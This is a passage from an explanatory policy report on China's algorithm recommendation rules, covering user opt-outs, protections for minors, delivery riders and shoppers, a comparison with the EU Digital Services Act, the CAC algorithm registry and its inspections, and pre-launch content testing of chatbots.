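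Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, tested something closer to what the law offers. They asked Chinese university students to switch off recommendations in their short-video apps, either for one session in a laboratory or for four weeks in the field, and measured their patience, meaning their willingness to wait for a larger reward. Switching off recommendations made only the men more patient, which they attribute to men's preference for more stimulating videos. They planned for about 300 people in the laboratory and 200 in the field. An effect found in only one sex needs to be repeated with more people before anyone relies on it.

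All these participants followed instructions, so the studies cannot show how many people would opt out on their own. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, designed a trial that could measure this. They planned to tell 800 Douyin users that switching off personalization may reduce overuse or broaden what they see, give 400 others unrelated information, check screenshots of everyone's settings, and ask why some people switched personalization back on. The trial was due to end in July 2025, but the registry lists no results for it either.

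### Minors and older people

Article 18 forbids providers from pushing content that could harm minors, such as by leading them to copy unsafe behaviour, and from using recommendation to get them addicted. In 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued a more detailed classification of content that may harm minors. It covers material that could encourage bad behaviour or damage their values, as well as misuse of their images and personal information. This gives companies more specific filtering criteria than "harmful tendencies", although deciding what damages a child's values still takes judgement.

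The usual tool for protecting minors is a separate mode. The Internet Society of China's voluntary standard advises companies to offer one and use it to limit things like time online. It also recommends a dedicated pool of suitable videos and warnings on content that children might imitate. A child who uses a parent's account in the ordinary mode does not get these protections.

Tencent, which owns WeChat, told the CAC's March 2025 session in Nanning that it had improved its minors' mode and its pool of content for teenagers, and had added reminders to rest at night. But the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied increased late-night use, although the campaign changed at most one in 400 of the videos a user saw. Tencent's reminders may work differently, but finding out would require measuring what people do after seeing one.

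For older people, Article 19 calls for services that suit everyday needs such as travel and medical care, and for action against online fraud. Tencent says it sends out corrections of health rumours and has an anti-fraud section. The standard recommends a mode with larger text, better-placed buttons and voice control. These changes make an app easier to use, but they don't show whether its recommender steers older users towards scams. A company could test that by running the same searches from accounts registered to users of different ages and comparing the advertisements and videos that follow.

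### Delivery riders

Under Article 20, companies that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms used to manage orders, pay, working time and rewards. The article sets no numerical limits, so later rules and the companies themselves have had to set them.

Under the 2024 campaign notice, delivery platforms had to disclose how they estimate delivery times, calculate fees and plan routes, and give riders a clear way to appeal, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). By the Nanning session in March 2025, Meituan said it had published its rules for estimating delivery times and, for difficult orders such as long trips, replaced the single estimated time with a range. A range such as 12:25 to 12:40 gives riders less reason to run red lights than a 12:30 deadline does.

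Meituan also announced that its app would give riders a fatigue warning after eight hours of deliveries in a day and log them off after 12. In March 2025 the company said this would soon apply nationwide. The cut-off is easy to verify, but it cannot guarantee rest, since riders could switch to a rival's app. Those who stop may also lose income unless Meituan pays more per order, and Article 20 protects pay as well as rest.

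In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that life-services platforms should avoid, covering food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing. According to TechNode, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments by May, including 13 changes at Meituan. Several platforms promised not to assign orders based on a worker's gender, age or past order-taking. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, platforms had also allowed more flexible delivery times and largely ended fines for lateness.

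These figures cover what companies changed or promised. They don't include riders' accidents, hours or earnings before and after the changes, which would show whether the work became safer or better paid. The CAC itself complained of "selective rectification" and of platforms that would not act until their competitors did. Platforms have a reason to wait, since one that gives riders more time may lose customers to a faster one. This is a good argument for binding rules that apply to all platforms at once.

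The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security proposed rules to protect gig workers on 8 October 2026. The 54-article draft covers couriers, ride-hailing drivers and livestreamers, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*. Companies would have to explain their algorithms to workers and could not use them to discriminate. A person would have to review any decision to stop giving someone work or ban their account. Article 17 of the Provisions requires companies to explain such decisions, but doesn't require a person to review them.

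### Shoppers

Article 21 bans "unreasonably differentiated" prices and terms based on consumers' preferences, buying habits and similar characteristics. The Chinese nickname for the practice is "killing the familiar" (杀熟), because loyal customers may pay more than new ones. The 2024 notice forbids companies from setting different prices for the same product by age, occupation or spending level. In May 2026, the life-services platforms promised not to use browsing history or willingness to pay when the conditions of sale are identical.

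The checklist starts from the original price, which must be the same for everyone. But Cai notes that companies now differentiate mostly through discounts. Suppose a travel app shows two people the same hotel room at 400 yuan but gives only one of them a 60-yuan coupon. The difference is probably lawful if every new customer gets that coupon, but probably unlawful if the app chose that person because its model predicted that the other would pay full price.

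Cai draws a similar line within groups. A shop may send coupons for baby products to parents, but it takes a legal risk if it then gives richer parents smaller ones. An inspector can see the price gap by comparing two phones, but needs the company's records of who received a coupon and why to find the reason for it. The checklist helps a little by requiring platforms to explain the rules of each promotion and to give users the true reason when they cannot claim a coupon.

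### How the EU's rules compare

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, imposes similar duties to explain recommendations and let users opt out, but it does not require platforms to promote mainstream values.

| Matter | China's Provisions | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the ranking | Basic principles, purpose and main workings (16) | Main parameters and the reasons for their importance (27); small firms exempt |
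| Refusing personalization | Non-targeted option or off switch, from any provider (17) | A feed without profiling, from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users (38) |
| Editing tags | Users can choose or delete them (17) | No specific duty |
| Addiction | No models that lead users to addiction (8) | The largest services must assess and reduce systemic risks (34, 35) |
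| Workers and prices | Specific duties (20, 21) | Left mainly to other EU laws |
| Highest fine | 100,000 yuan | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover |

China's rules reach more companies and more kinds of algorithm than the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The EU covers dispatch algorithms in a separate directive on platform work, which also requires human oversight of automated decisions. The deadline for member states to put that directive into national law is 2 December 2026. The DSA is stronger on outside checks, since the largest platforms must pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The two are similar on addiction, which the DSA treats as a potential systemic risk, as Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*.

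European users have had trouble with opt-outs too. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, in its case against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but kept returning people to the profiled one, for example when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to remember the user's choice. China's checklist bans repeatedly asking users to switch back, and switching them back without asking would be a clearer breach of Article 17.

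In June 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, made commitments by AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and its highly personalized feed, breached the DSA. Its first fine under the Act, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not concern the opt-out or ranking parameters. China's Provisions give researchers no such right of access, and Article 28 obliges companies to open their systems only to regulators.

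## Filing an algorithm and passing inspection

Users and researchers can see only what a recommender shows. Articles 23 to 30 of the Provisions let regulators examine how it works, using a registry in which companies describe their algorithms and inspections at which companies must supply records, data and technical help.

The idea of a registry is older than the Provisions. Sheehan traces the earliest public call for one to 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry, neither the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. While the CAC was consulting on the Provisions, another expert told it about New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. That directory helps citizens check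 on their government, whereas China's registry covers private companies and gives the state far more information than it gives citizens.

### Who has to file

Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", terms the Provisions do not define. A 2018 CAC regulation on security assessments uses the same terms. It covers forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could mobilize people to act.

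Many companies were unsure at first whether they had to file. According to Sheehan, the first batch of filings ranged from search-engine filters to apps that recommend parenting tips. The delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me also filed, although assigning delivery orders has little to do with public opinion.

Article 23 requires regulators to grade providers by their influence on public opinion, the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data, and how much the algorithm interferes with what users do. A video app with 300 million users is therefore likely to get closer attention than a parenting app.

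### From launch to closure

Suppose a company launches a short-video app. It has 10 working days to file its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. It must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry if the papers are complete, or refuse and explain why if they are not. Once the filing is accepted, the company must display the number prominently in the app, with a link to the entry.

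Kite could thus run for about eight weeks before the regulator has to answer. The test in Article 25 is whether the papers are complete, not how well the app promotes mainstream values. Weibo's "hot search" list was in the first batch of filings, but the company still received a warning in September 2025 for the gossip on its trending lists.

If any of the filed information changes, Kite has 10 working days to update it. Adding a shopping feed would probably count as a change, but routine retraining probably would not, so the filing could stay accurate while the ranking changed a good deal. If Kite closes, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing. The CAC cancels the filing itself if Kite fails to, if Kite obtained it with false information, or if Kite loses its business licence for a serious violation.

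### What the public can read

The registry opened on 1 March 2022, the day the Provisions took effect, and the CAC listed the first 30 algorithms on 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. They came from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that a public entry was usually a single page with six short answers and almost no meaningful detail.

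Their example is Weibo's entry for hot searches, which amounts to this formula:

popularity = (searches + discussion + dissemination) × interaction rate coefficient

Suppose a flood scores 40 for searches, 30 for discussion and 30 for dissemination, while a singer's divorce scores 60, 30 and 30. Added together, these scores put the divorce ahead by 120 to 100. With a coefficient of 1.3 for the flood and 1 for the divorce, the flood leads by 130 to 120. The coefficient determines which topic comes first, but the formula does not show how Weibo calculates it, how Weibo measures the three kinds of popularity, over what period, or what it does about fake accounts.

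Weibo's chief executive said in 2025 that the company gives extra weight to labelled media posts, but the formula has no separate term for that weight. It might be part of one of the popularity scores, or Weibo might have added it after 2022. Either way, a reader cannot use the formula to check whether, or by how much, Weibo promotes mainstream content. Sheehan and Du think someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the formula.

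Some entries are more informative. According to Sheehan, Meituan states in its entry that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. This claim is specific enough to be worth checking, but a rider who sees only the final deadline cannot check it.

### What only the regulator sees

Companies tell the CAC more than it publishes. Sheehan and Du worked out some of the unpublished requirements from screenshots in the registry's user manual. A company must name each open-source and self-built dataset it used for training and state where the data came from. It must disclose whether the algorithm takes in biometric data, such as faces, or other personal information. It also uploads a security self-assessment, which Sheehan thinks companies probably model on the CAC's 2018 rules.

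The manual has no screenshots for two other headings, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism". If the CAC asks Kite how many extra points a state newspaper's clip receives, the answer probably goes under "Algorithm Strategy". Companies do not appear to hand over their code.

Sheehan attributes the secrecy to concern for trade secrets, which Article 29 forbids inspectors to disclose. The secrecy also limits who can judge an algorithm. Sheehan and Du contrast the filings with model cards, short documents that AI developers publish about their models, which often compare performance across demographic groups. The Chinese registry focuses on security, which the government defines. Nobody outside the government could use the public entries to tell whether an algorithm treats, say, migrant workers worse than others.

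### The 2022 inspections

The CAC ran its first algorithm campaign from 8 April to early December 2022, starting five weeks after the Provisions took effect. It was one of the regulator's Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright") campaigns, which are time-limited drives against particular online problems. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) contains the official instructions.

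Companies first had to compare their algorithms with the Provisions and correct any problems. Joint teams led by the CAC then visited some companies, focusing on large platforms that could influence public opinion, and local offices could inspect others. Officials also pressed companies to file their algorithms and appoint staff for algorithm security. Inspectors were to set a deadline for improvement if they found weak measures or poor results.

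The notice told officials to urge companies to spread more positive energy, but gave no way to measure it. An inspector could confirm that Kite had appointed a security team and written a policy on good content, but had to use judgement to decide whether its feed was positive enough.

### Logs and self-assessments in 2024–25

The campaign that produced the checklist on opt-outs and prices ran from 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025 and was more specific about evidence. TechNode reported that the campaign also targeted rigged trending lists and that the CAC set up an email address for public complaints.

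The campaign's checklist required companies to explain, with examples, how they rank trending topics and to keep logs for inspectors. According to Cai, the Guantao lawyer, the logs must record the time, each topic's rank and the data behind its popularity score. Companies also had to monitor suspicious accounts, assess the security of their models regularly, and document how they review their algorithms.

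The logs are more useful to an inspector than the public formula. Suppose Weibo's log for 9 p.m. gives the flood 130 points, the divorce 120, and a Party meeting 45, but the meeting is in first place. An inspector who sorts the topics by score can see that something other than popularity put it there. The inspector would still have to decide whether this was the promotion that Article 11 requires or the manipulation that Article 14 forbids. Topics that a company has removed are harder to find, because Cai's list of what the logs contain does not expressly include topics kept off the ranking.

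Self-assessments are weaker evidence because the company being judged writes them. Cai suggests that companies document their protections against addiction and repetitive feeds by including a flowchart or simplified code in the filing and keeping the supporting data. A flowchart can show that Kite reminds people to go to bed but not whether they do so, so an inspector would need to see experimental results as well as the design.

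On 19 January 2025, before this campaign ended, the CAC began a month-long Spring Festival campaign, in which it told officials to check recommendation features more often.

The CAC announced its findings on 22 May. Douyin had added a tool that lets users review what they have recently watched and adjust their preferences, and Xiaohongshu had added a similar one with an "Explore More" button. An official acknowledged that such features did not always work, criticized the low quality of recommended content, and promised regular inspections, according to Dou (2025) in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*.

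The criticism is more credible because an agency that has just run a campaign has good reason to call it a success. But the criticism is not very useful to a company, because Dou reports no measurements behind it and "low quality" could mean that feeds were repetitive, vulgar or short of mainstream content.

In the 2022 notice, regulators threatened to punish violations under the Provisions, but the penalties against Weibo and Kuaishou do not show that they used the Provisions' own fines or suspensions. The warnings were based on the older content rules, and Kuaishou's 2026 fine was almost 1,200 times the Provisions' maximum, so it must have had another legal basis. For a company as large as Kuaishou, regulators' power to demand records and corrections probably matters more than the Provisions' fines.

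### What a thin registry can teach

Sheehan and Du think even a thin registry is useful to the regulator. Before it existed, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". At one meeting, ByteDance staff had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials in metaphors and simplified language. With the registry, the CAC can at least see which influential algorithms exist, identify where it lacks information, and ask for more. Sheehan and Du compare the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which looked clumsy until the government learned enough to tighten them.

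The 2024 checklist fits their prediction. Weibo's 2022 entry gave a formula without numbers, and two years later regulators asked for the numbers. The registry may not have been the reason, since the public was complaining about rigged trending lists anyway.

More information also helps only if officials can interpret it, and Sheehan and Du point out that even developers struggle to explain what deep-learning systems do. How much this matters depends on the duty. An inspector can check whether Kite puts approved clips on its front page by counting them, but checking whether Kite's model leads users to addiction requires knowing what people would have watched under a different model.

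### How later AI rules use the registry

The CAC has reused the registry for newer kinds of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, calls it "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each later regulation easier to create.

The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 extended filing to companies that supply the technology behind AI-generated media. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the version it offers business clients. Article 17 of the generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 Provisions. The same rules require chatbots' answers to reflect "core socialist values", so the state's requirements on values now cover text that software generates as well as content it recommends.

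The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) surveys the rules that have followed. Since July 2026, companies that offer AI companions have had to submit a security assessment in several situations, such as when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Ethics rules from March 2026 require outside experts to review some high-risk AI, including models that can steer public consciousness. A company can skip this review if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review.

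### Testing chatbots before launch

A filing designed for recommenders does not suit chatbots very well. Kite chooses among clips that already exist, so the company can check them before showing them. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a one-page description gives little idea of what the chatbot will write.

Regulators therefore added a second filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs it from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in April to June 2024. Bit Wise found that the original filing was largely a formality. For the second, a company submits its security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts for testing the model before launch. If the officials are dissatisfied,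 the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

The lawyers agreed that the tests focus on content but disagreed about who runs them. Some said provincial offices ran them, others said these offices only forwarded documents to Beijing, and some said the CAC used outside agencies. The procedure was changing so quickly that two companies filing a few months apart could have different experiences.

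A draft standard from October 2023 shows what passing might involve. According to Sheehan, objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive prompts a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions.

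The final version, TC260-003, came out in February 2024 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates core socialist values, includes calls to overthrow the state, damage to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Testers ask a chatbot at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable.

This makes the value target testable, unlike "positive energy" in a video feed, but mostly by turning the values into a list of things to avoid. A chatbot that writes only bland, harmless answers could pass, whereas Article 6 of the Provisions requires a recommender to actively promote approved values.

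### Registration or licensing?

Scholars disagree about whether China has a registration system for generative AI, which records what companies do, or a licensing system, which lets the state decide whether they may do it. Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, cites lawyers who have observed that many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan thinks the process has become more like licensing, because regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety.

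For public chatbots, the evidence in Bit Wise favours Sheehan's view. A company cannot launch while it is still trying to pass, so having to keep trying has much the same effect as being refused a licence. This is true even if, as one lawyer said, a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust its model and try again.

Nobody outside the government knows how often filings fail, because the CAC publishes only the successful ones. The news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 percent of China's 305 models were registered. The rest were not necessarily rejected, since research institutions built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

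Zhang's description fits a lighter route that the CAC now offers, in which an app that merely connects to an already filed model only has to register with the local office. As written, the Provisions also describe registration for recommenders, since companies file after launch. But Cai writes that companies must submit a security management report and have it reviewed before launch. Cai discusses recommenders and generative AI together, so this requirement may apply only to generative AI. If it also applies to recommenders, the practice is stricter than Article 24.

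### The registry in late 2026

A total of 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Local registrations, the lighter route, more than doubled in ten months.

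Other counts are much higher because they cover different filings. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025, when the national filing covered only a few hundred services. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* explains that the registry has separate datasets for recommenders, deep synthesis and generative AI. The 3,739 figure probably comes mainly from the deep synthesis list. Neither that figure nor the CAC's totals show how many recommenders are on file.

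On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China closed the original algorithm registry and moved filings for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services into one system. The law may be consolidated too. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the July 2026 draft revision of the Internet Information Service Management Measures would expand them from 27 articles to 94 and bring in duties from dozens of separate rules, including those on recommenders and generative AI. The Measures rank above the Provisions in Chinese law, so duties moved into them could carry much larger fines.
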